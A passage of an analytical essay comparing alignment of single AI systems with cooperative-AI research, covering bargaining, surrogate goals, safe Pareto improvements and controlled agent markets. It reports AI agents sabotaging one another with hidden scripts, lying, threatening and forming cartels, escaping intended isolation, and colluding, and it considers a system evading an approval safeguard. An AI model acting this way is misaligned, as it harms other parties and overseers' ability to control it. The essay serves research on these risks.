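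Shah's estimates would put him in a third position. He thought that if people concerned about the long-term future did nothing extra, there was about a 10% risk of an existential catastrophe from failures of intent alignment. The estimate was not higher largely because companies have strong incentives to prevent such failures. But he was also much more optimistic than Critch that governments and other institutions would cope with AI by default.

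Kosoy was not convinced that social alignment should be the main focus. She thought the value of making AI systems good at coordinating depended on how many of them hold power. If a single system dominates the world, it has no other powerful system to coordinate with, and what matters is who controls it. If companies and governments own most of the powerful systems, she expected these owners to gain power until the rest of the population no longer mattered, unless regulation spread access to AI more widely. She thought coordination between AI systems would matter most if personal AI systems together had at least as much power as those of companies and governments. She added that if atomic alignment is flawed, people might be better off with AI systems that are bad at coordinating.

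Another commenter asked why anyone would rely entirely on aligning single systems when the alternative was relatively neglected. Christiano answered that he wasn't proposing this, and wanted to understand why Critch thought the alternative mattered much more even before accounting for neglect. Knowing that a problem is neglected doesn't answer that question, because the problem may also be small.

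### Which methods could produce the benefits?

In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah described three ways in which cooperative AI could reduce existential risk. AI systems that are better at cooperating with any kind of agent should be less likely to fall into conflicts or commitment races. Systems that are better at cooperating with people should be easier to align with their owners and should get on better with everyone else. AI that helps others cooperate could reduce many other dangers, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

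Shah was most enthusiastic about AI that helps others cooperate, because it offered the most room for improvement. An AI system that negotiates well for its owner is almost a special case, because it helps its owner cooperate with someone else. His view suggests that a good AI mediator for human diplomats might reduce existential risk more than a better bargaining algorithm for machines would. However, the Schmidt Sciences call described earlier excludes help for human negotiators.

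He was less enthusiastic about the field's usual method, multi-agent reinforcement learning, which he thought was a plausible but not an obvious way to make AI systems cooperate. Developers might do better to train a large language model and then use people's judgements to teach it to be cooperative.

Most leading AI agents now run on language models that developers adjusted with human feedback, so this suggestion has held up. But the feedback has mostly taught models to assist a user rather than to deal with a rival. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that developers don't currently train agents based on language models for strategic interactions with competing or hostile agents. Researchers have made multi-agent reinforcement learning produce cooperation more reliably, but nobody has yet applied those techniques to the most advanced systems.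 Doing so could therefore be useful now, although Critch expected multi-agent reinforcement learning to be popular but mostly unhelpful.

### What does the evidence since 2025 add?

Critch was right that preference learning would not stay neglected, since training on human preferences has become a standard part of building language models. But the profit motive has not produced reliable alignment, even at one of the richest AI companies in the world, whose agents attacked Hugging Face. This supports Christiano's view that extra work on aligning individual systems still matters.

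Other researchers have moved closer to Critch's view that such work isn't enough. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that groups of agents trade inside controlled markets, where people can audit transactions and track each agent's reputation.

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that even a perfectly aligned system can take part in harmful collective behaviour. They imagine three competing reservation systems that make false bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and people go without dinner while tables in "full" restaurants stand empty, even though each system has done its job. The example shows how such a failure could happen, but the harm is far smaller than extinction, and the general argument doesn't establish how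 much existential risk would remain if every system were aligned.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, thinks that aligning a whole group of agents wouldn't be enough either, because the same problem returns when the group deals with people and institutions. He would rather invest in making society more resilient. He quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a longstanding AI safety organisation, which instead calls for halting all AI development until researchers solve alignment. Großmann concedes that the experiments he cites don't show that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted.

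The same difficulty affects an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Three copies of a Claude model each received instructions to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. They soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began disabling each other's accounts and running hidden scripts that shut down each other's work. Of the 120 runs with Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking out the others or without a settlement.

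Anthropic concludes that cooperativeness doesn't automatically follow from other capabilities. Its more capable Mythos models often locked out the other agents before agreeing to a truce. Anthropic argues that developers need stronger multi-agent alignment.

Christiano could reasonably treat this behaviour as an ordinary alignment failure. Nobody who asks for a program in a different language wants malicious code. In many of the successful runs, the agents explained the conflict and asked a person to intervene, which a well-aligned agent would have done at the start. But developers who tested each agent alone would not have seen the sabotage, because it would have had no other agent to target. Even if the remedy is to align individual systems better, researchers need to test agents in groups to find the problem.

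Teams of AI agents can also fail without any conflict. A post on Anthropic's alignment blog describes software tasks in which a team of agents divided the work and each solved its own part separately. No agent kept track of the ethical goal for the whole system, whereas a single agent was more likely to consider the whole problem. Critch's medical bill is a similar example, in which everyone does part of the job and nobody is responsible for the result.

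Critch has continued to look to institutions for a solution. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes ways AI could kill all or almost all humans. Critch and Tsimerman hoped that publishing these possibilities would build public support for prevention, since large institutions often need such support before they can act.

### Comparing the two kinds of work

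The safety of groups of AI systems still seems to get little attention, although the evidence is patchy. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a study of how research on AI safety and AI ethics connects, found only six papers linking the two fields on collective safety, the rarest theme it identified. That count excludes work that stays within one field. Will Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), found almost no multi-agent tests in the reports that companies publish with new models. The only ones he named were some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5 and a simulated contest between vending businesses.

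Companies have strong reasons to make their own agents work together. Anderson, who works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, says OpenAI believes that training agents to take orders from a coordinating agent was an important reason the July agents deferred to one another. Training agents to look after themselves has caused different problems. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels in the vending contest.

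The two kinds of work also differ in who has to use the results. A developer can make its own system safer by adopting an alignment method alone, but a bargaining method usually helps only if both sides adopt it. If two rival governments each have an independent 60% chance of adopting it, the chance that both do is only 36%. Alignment faces a similar problem when many developers can build dangerous systems, because one careless developer might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

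| | Aligning single systems | Helping systems and their owners cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm addressed** | A powerful system competently pursues something nobody wants | Systems with different owners fight, carry out threats or reach deals that harm outsiders |
| **Does the benefit depend on alignment succeeding?** | The work is itself an attempt to make it succeed | Mostly yes, though avoiding spite and detecting collusion could help if it fails |
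| **Steps from a result to lower risk** | The method works on very capable systems, and every developer of a dangerous system uses it | A grave dispute arises that the systems would otherwise have handled badly, both sides have adopted the method, and it works under pressure |
| **Commercial incentive** | Strong for pleasing customers, weaker for preventing rare or hidden failures | Strong for teamwork among one company's agents, weak for peace between rivals or protecting outsiders |
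| **Neglect** | Low for preference learning, probably higher for failures that customers don't notice | Low for multi-agent learning in general, high for safety tests of groups of advanced agents |
| **Danger of backfiring** | Powerful systems arrive sooner, and give more power to whoever controls them | Companies run larger fleets with fewer people, and agents become better at colluding |

Commercial incentives vary as much within alignment research and within cooperative AI research as between the two. An alignment researcher who makes a chatbot more pleasant to use and a cooperative AI researcher who helps a company's agents divide up their tasks are both doing work that companies would probably have paid for anyway, so neither can claim much credit for reducing existential risk.

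## Should research on high-stakes interactions come first?

A funder who has decided to spend money on cooperative AI to reduce existential risk still has to choose between projects. One team might want to study how AI systems would bargain in a nuclear crisis, and another how delivery robots from rival companies could share a pavement. To compare them, the funder can multiply four numbers:

*chance that a dangerous interaction arises × chance that it ends in catastrophe × proportion by which the research cuts that danger × share of the work that nobody else would have done*

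The product is an estimate of *R*₀ − *R*₁, which is how much the project reduces existential risk. The table shows this estimate for two projects that cost the same. All the numbers are invented.

| | High-stakes project | Everyday project |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of a crisis** | 10% | 10% |
| **Chance that the crisis ends in catastrophe** | 5% | 5% |
| **Effect on the failures it studies** | Cuts them by 1% | Cuts them by 10% |
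| **Share of that effect that carries over to crises** | All of it | 5% |
| **Share of the work nobody else would have done** | 80% | 10% |
| **Fall in existential risk** | 0.004 percentage points | 0.00025 percentage points |

The everyday project is ten times better at its own task but reduces existential risk by one sixteenth as much, because little of what it achieves carries over to crises and companies would have paid for most of it anyway. The two projects would reduce the risk equally if 80% of the everyday project's effect carried over. If companies neglected the everyday work, so that half of it would not have been done otherwise, 16% would be enough.

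The 1% is the least certain number in the table. Nobody has measured how much a piece of bargaining theory reduces the danger in a nuclear crisis, and the reduction could easily be zero. The high-stakes project stays ahead if it cuts the danger by more than about 0.06%, but no funder could distinguish a reduction that small from none at all. Either project could also do harm, for instance by making collusion easier. So the comparison depends on whether researchers have methods that could plausibly help in a crisis.

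### Bargaining, verification and spite

Bargaining research tries to stop AI systems from making demands that can't all be met. Besides the overseers' manual described earlier, the Center on Long-Term Risk has worked on *collaborative game specification*, in which two systems agree on an explicit model of their dispute before they bargain. Suppose A's system estimates a 20% chance that B would carry out a threat, when the true figure is 90%. A's system refuses to give in, and B probably carries out the threat. If the two had first agreed on how credible the threat was, A might have settled. But each side has reason to argue for a model that favours it, and the center acknowledges that the method doesn't resolve incompatible demands. The center has also studied how AI developers could agree in advance on bargaining standards for their systems.

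Verification research studies what each side can find out about the other. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of an American missile launch was a false alarm. An AI system that retaliates automatically needs a substitute for that judgement. Suppose a country secretly breaks an arms agreement in 1% of months, and its rival's monitor detects 90% of violations but also raises a false alarm in 1% of the other months. Only about 48% of alarms would be real. If the rival waits for two independent monitors to agree, about 99% of alarms would be real, but it would catch only 81% of violations. Research could improve this tradeoff with better monitors, or with audits that let each side inspect the other's AI without learning its military secrets.

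Researchers who study spite ask how AI systems might come to value harming others. Besides the selection for relative success described earlier, the Center on Long-Term Risk borrows other possible explanations from human evolution. People may have evolved to enjoy punishing those who broke agreements, or to hurt opponents even when this also hurt themselves, because it showed that they wouldn't back down. Groups that harm outsiders may also do better than other groups. Some AI training could create similar pressures.

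Developers could run a simple test for spite after training, in which an agent can give up one point to take three from a stranger it will never meet again. An agent that keeps doing this gains nothing, so it may value the harm itself. The group doesn't yet know how such a preference could lead to vast suffering rather than petty harm.

### Redirecting a threat

*Safe Pareto improvements* are the most developed of the bargaining tools. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off. It is safe if this is true however the parties would have bargained, so they don't have to agree on who would have won. The idea grew out of surrogate goals, which are harmless substitute targets. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* called them a "honeypot" for threats.

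Oesterheld explained the idea to Filan with a case of blackmail. A man lets an AI system manage his money. A woman who thinks he owes her $20 considers threatening to report his bank account. She might be right about the debt, so it isn't obvious whether the system should pay. The worst outcome is that she makes the threat, the system refuses, and she carries it out. The man can protect himself as follows:

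1. He opens a second account that he doesn't care about.
2. He tells his system to mind losing the second account as much as he would mind losing the first, and never to give in to threats against the first. The woman can see these instructions.
3. She threatens the second account instead, and the system is as likely to pay her as it would have been before.
4. If the system refuses and she carries out the threat, the man loses only a dummy account.

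Suppose the system gives in 70% of the time, and losing the real account would cost the man $500. Carrying out the threat costs the woman $5 of her time for the real account and $4 for the dummy. Without the dummy, the man loses $164 on average and the woman gains $12.50. With the dummy, he loses $14 and she gains $12.80. Both are better off, although they still disagree about the debt.

If both accounts cost the same to report, the woman would gain nothing from the dummy and might not bother with it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda therefore describes a version in which the new AI system cares slightly more about the substitute than its owner cares about the real thing. The difference should be small, because threats that cost less are also more tempting. At a cost of $5, the threat is worth making only if the system gives in more than 20% of the time, and lowering the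 cost to $4 reduces that threshold to about 17%.

In a dispute between governments, the real target might be a city and the substitute an uncrewed platform at sea.

Two parties can also make such a change together. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two imaginary countries that want the same oil-rich desert. Each parliament lets a commission decide whether to demand the desert, and war breaks out if both commissions send troops. The parliaments could instead tell the commissions to send only a leader to make the claim, and to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were as bad as war. Each instruction applies only if the other parliament gives a matching one. The commissions should then make the same demands as before, but incompatible demands no longer start a war, so both countries gain.

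The result assumes that the commissions never choose an option when another is better no matter what the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Neither assumption requires anyone to predict which demands the commissions will make.

The countries still have to agree on what happens if both leaders claim the desert, such as dividing it or giving it all to one country. Filan thought this looked like the original bargaining problem again, and Oesterheld conceded that in some settings the problem makes the approach useless. But Oesterheld thought the approach still helps when war is worse for each country than losing the entire desert, because even the replacement a country likes least then leaves it better off than war.

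That condition is much more likely to hold in a potential catastrophe than in ordinary business. Oesterheld contrasted this with two people deciding how to split a new company. If one of them needs at least 20% to make joining worthwhile and accepts exactly 20%, that person is no better off than if they hadn't joined. So safe Pareto improvements may have little commercial value even though they are the best tool for a crisis, which makes companies less likely to develop them.

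### What can break the scheme?

The man in the blackmail example could secretly tell his system to ignore threats against the dummy account. If the woman suspects this, she has no reason to go along with the plan.

He could also take advantage of her without any secret instructions. Suppose he can choose among ten AI systems to manage his money. Once he knows that he loses only a dummy account when the system refuses, he has a reason to hire one that refuses more often. If the refusal rate rises from 30% to 90%, her average result falls from a gain of $12.80 to a loss of $1.60. She can't tell which system he would otherwise have hired, so she may reject the plan even if he is honest. Oesterheld thought this problem was less serious when the man visibly uses the same system in situations where no dummy is possible.

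The Center on Long-Term Risk is trying to work out what the woman would need to know. She might only need to know that the man's system makes the same demands whether or not she takes part. But a system could meet that condition by always demanding 60% of what is in dispute, even though it would have demanded only 50% if it had known from the start that she would refuse. If the other side needs protection against this too, developers would have to adopt surrogate goals before their systems make any other decisions about bargaining.

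Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* raised the problem of private information, where the two sides may not know exactly how much more or less attractive the substitute is than the real target. If the man overestimates how easy the dummy account is to report, the woman may still prefer to threaten the real one.

Filan objected that the plan requires people to misalign their AI deliberately, which could easily go wrong if they misunderstand the situation. Oesterheld replied that real owners would probably give the AI a more general instruction, such as adopting a surrogate goal in the way they would have wanted. That makes the method depend on the AI understanding its owner very well, so it adds to alignment work rather than replacing it.

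Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of a rule that an AI system must never change its values without human approval. If a war had wiped out humanity, the system could no longer ask for approval to adopt a surrogate goal. The group suggests an exception for surrogate goals when it is impossible to consult people. But a misaligned system might claim that its new goal was a surrogate, or make itself unreachable, so the exception could weaken an important safeguard to cover a rare case.

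### Promises that a rival can check

Surrogate goals require a rival to trust what is going on inside an AI system. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) looked for safe Pareto improvements that need only promises a rival can check afterwards. In their example, melting ice opens a seaway between two countries, and each can claim the disputed part by sending its navy or by making an announcement. If only one sends its navy, it gets a payoff of 5 and the other gets 0. If both do, they go to war.

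The countries first play a *token game*, in which each writes its choice on paper and they reveal the papers together. They have already promised what they will really do after each combination. If one paper has "navy" and the other has "announcement", they hold a public lottery between two outcomes that favour different countries. The first country still gets 5 on average, but the other now gets 2. Anyone can check whether the countries obeyed the lottery, so courts or the fear of a bad reputation could enforce the promise. The decision-makers could be AI systems or people.

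*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) added payments between the players. In one of its games, each side can insist or yield, and B can also concede completely, which gives A 8 and B nothing. B would never normally concede, because yielding is always better for it, but conceding produces a large total that the two sides can share through payments.

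| Choices in the token game | Original payoffs (A, B) | New payoffs (A, B) | What the sides do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both insist | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Hold a lottery between fighting and both yielding |
| A insists, B yields | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | B concedes and A pays it 3 |
| A yields, B insists | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | B concedes and A pays it 5 |
| Both yield | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | B concedes and A pays it 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This keeps the structure of the game the same, so the players have no new reason to insist. It also means a clash must stay unpleasant. To bring the average down to −2, the lottery has to end in a real fight with probability 5/12, or about 42%.

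That is a serious drawback if the fight is a nuclear war. The payoffs include only what A and B care about, and A and B would be equally satisfied if both yielded and each then destroyed 5 units of its own wealth. For everyone else, that would be far better than a 42% chance of war. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also studied promises to destroy wealth, but only as a way to make more improvements possible for the players. A researcher concerned with extinction would have to add the condition that no lottery includes the catastrophe.

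In tests on 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine options per player, payments and promises to destroy wealth made safe Pareto improvements possible substantially more often than earlier methods did. But payments tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to use. The games were randomly generated rather than drawn from real disputes, and no AI systems played them.

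DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, asked whether each party would want to take part in the first place. They used an everyday example in which two AI assistants choose a time for a meeting:

| | B's assistant: slot 1 | B's assistant: slot 2 | B's assistant: slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A's assistant: slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
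| **A's assistant: slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **A's assistant: slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If each assistant insists on its owner's favourite slot, there is no meeting. A *renegotiation program* predicts this and offers a replacement, such as slot 3. If the other program offers the same replacement, both accept it. Otherwise, each keeps to its original plan.

DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, owners have no reason to avoid such programs. The programs also guarantee each owner a minimum payoff, equal to the lowest that owner could get in any deal that can't be improved for one side without hurting the other. This minimum is 1 in the meeting example, and in the game of chicken described earlier it would be 1 instead of −100.

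The proof assumes that the programs can read each other's code exactly, and that owners don't expect others to punish a program for being willing to renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk now wants to test the second assumption, because a party that refuses to renegotiate might bargain harder against anyone it knows has a fallback. The Center also thinks one of the published algorithms needs changing because it offers a fallback unconditionally, which others could exploit.

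The group expects advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without its help, so it works mostly to prevent developers or early AI systems from ruling them out. This lowers the share of the benefit attributable to the research. If that share is 20% rather than the 80% in the opening comparison, the high-stakes project reduces risk by 0.001 percentage points, still four times as much as the everyday project.

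The group also plans to test whether current models endorse commitments that would rule out these improvements. It has found that models mostly reason poorly about the subject, but it calls that evidence anecdotal and doesn't know how well test results will apply to future systems. So far, this research has produced a fairly detailed theory but no evidence that it would work between powerful AI systems.

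### The case for everyday research

Researchers can already test everyday cooperation with AI systems that people use. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* concerns personal assistants that schedule meetings and self-driving cars that share a road. In both cases, several people delegate decisions to machines that then have to interact. Governments that delegate decisions to AI would be in the same position, but researchers cannot test those systems in thousands of real nuclear crises to see how often they fail.

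Researchers need many trials because the failures that cause disasters may be rare. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 interactions, they need about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure. Scheduling assistants could provide that many in an afternoon. But the result would apply only to interactions like those tested, and researchers might learn very little from it about how the same systems behave under threat.

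Everyday interactions may also establish norms and protocols that last. Email's designers didn't include a reliable way to check who had sent a message, and forged senders are still a problem. If AI agents begin trading on a large scale without a way to prove their identity or show that they have kept a promise, adding one later may be as hard as it has been for email. Governments might then have to build their own tools in the middle of a crisis.

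Years of ordinary trade could also help, by giving systems from rival countries some of the shared conventions that Oesterheld feared they would lack. But a convention for splitting the cost of a late delivery won't resolve a dispute over who owns an island, and military systems may have had little contact with the commercial ones.

Small failures can also add up to a lot of harm. If a billion deals between agents each waste one cent a day, the loss is $10 million a day, or about $3.7 billion a year. A loss that size is a good reason for companies and governments to fund research, but it is not existential, because people could recover from it.

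Accumulation becomes more dangerous when one failure causes others. Suppose each failed deal causes *r* more on average. If *r* is less than 1, one failure leads to 1/(1 − *r*) failures, counting the original. That is 2 failures when *r* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. If *r* is greater than 1, the chain can keep growing until few deals are left to fail. Research that lowers *r* from 0.99 to 0.9 would cut the damage by 90%, even if it never prevented an initial failure.

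Even an enormous chain of failed deals would not normally kill everyone. It could do so only if the agents controlled something people can't live without, such as food or power supplies, and people couldn't take over in time.

### When ordinary commerce is the danger

The opening comparison assumes that research on everyday interactions has to carry over to a separate crisis. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues give a reason to question this. If general intelligence first appears as a network of specialised agents, that network could become dangerous through ordinary purchases between them. For example, an agent that can plan but not write software could hire a second agent to write it and pay a third to run it.

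In that case, people who study agent commerce would be studying a high-stakes interaction directly. The carry-over would be 100%, but the funder would need a new estimate of how likely the danger is, because an estimate for a nuclear crisis would not apply to a network of agents.

The controlled markets that Tomašev and colleagues propose would let people watch the agents as a group. Operators could seal a market off from the human economy or limit the connections between the two. They might notice, for example, that hundreds of agents were buying computing power for the same unknown customer, and stop the purchases.

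Reputation is a weak safeguard if agents can easily replace their identities. Suppose an agent can gain $100 by cheating and buy a new identity for $5. It can cheat, abandon its bad reputation and start again. Requiring a $200 deposit that the agent loses if it cheats would remove the profit, as long as someone detects the cheating. But if all the agents in a deal are colluding, none of them has a reason to report the cheating.

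Companies may also leave a controlled market for a cheaper one with fewer rules. The agents that attacked Hugging Face communicated in an environment where OpenAI had meant to isolate them, so attempts to isolate a market might fail too. Tomašev and colleagues' proposal is useful mainly as a list of things to build and try to break while agent economies are still small. Companies have little reason to pay for controls that slow trade, so much of the research on those controls could be work that wouldn't otherwise get done.

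### Which everyday projects would carry over?

Existing experiments give little reason to assume that improvements carry over. Models behaved very differently when Cobben and colleagues removed the story from a dilemma, and messages that improved results in most games caused more crashes in chicken. An everyday project could therefore make models behave worse in dangerous disputes. The ratings below are guesses based on how much each kind of project has in common with a dangerous dispute.

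| Everyday project | What it has in common with a crisis | What it lacks | Likely carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars merging in traffic | Strangers make very fast decisions | Serious disagreement about the outcome | Low |
| Scheduling with incompatible demands | Each side can hold out for what it prefers | Fear, deception and large losses | Moderate for testing renegotiation |
| Games such as Diplomacy | Players form alliances, make threats and break promises | Consequences outside the game | Uncertain |
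| Identity and audit tools for commerce | Governments could use similar tools | Attackers with the resources of a state | Fairly high if rivals adopt them |
| Faster purchases by shopping agents | Very little | Nearly everything | Close to zero |

Traffic research would score higher if it studied how faults spread. If every car from one manufacturer misreads the same signal, engineers face a problem similar to that of two countries whose warning systems share a flaw. But manufacturers will themselves pay for a project that only gets cars through a junction more quickly, so the Cooperative AI Foundation is sensibly reluctant to fund such narrow applications.

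Scheduling is a useful test case because it can include the central difficulty of bargaining, which is that each side prefers a different agreement. Researchers could build renegotiation programs into real scheduling assistants and see whether owners demand more once they know there is a fallback. If they do so even when only a meeting is at stake, that would cast doubt on the theory's assumptions. If they don't, governments might still do so when they have more to gain. The test is therefore better at exposing flaws in a method than at showing that the method would work in a crisis.

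A government can use commercial identity and audit tools even if AI systems behave differently in a war than in a shop. A signature that proves which system made a promise works the same way for a delivery contract and an arms agreement, provided that a hostile state can't forge it. Developers might never make a commercial version that secure, so a funder could pay for the extra security and leave the rest to companies.

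Funders should put high-stakes interactions first when choosing which problems to solve, but everyday settings are often the best place to test the solutions. An applicant who wants to study scheduling should be able to name a kind of failure in scheduling that would also occur in a crisis, and explain why companies won't fix it. Researchers who study crises should have to identify a part of their theory that an everyday experiment could disprove.

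Priority also depends on how much useful work is left to do. The first few researchers to study how early AI systems might rule out safe agreements could find mistakes that are easy to prevent, while the twentieth might find very little. If another high-stakes project would cut the danger by only 0.05%, the everyday project in the opening comparison would be the better use of the money.
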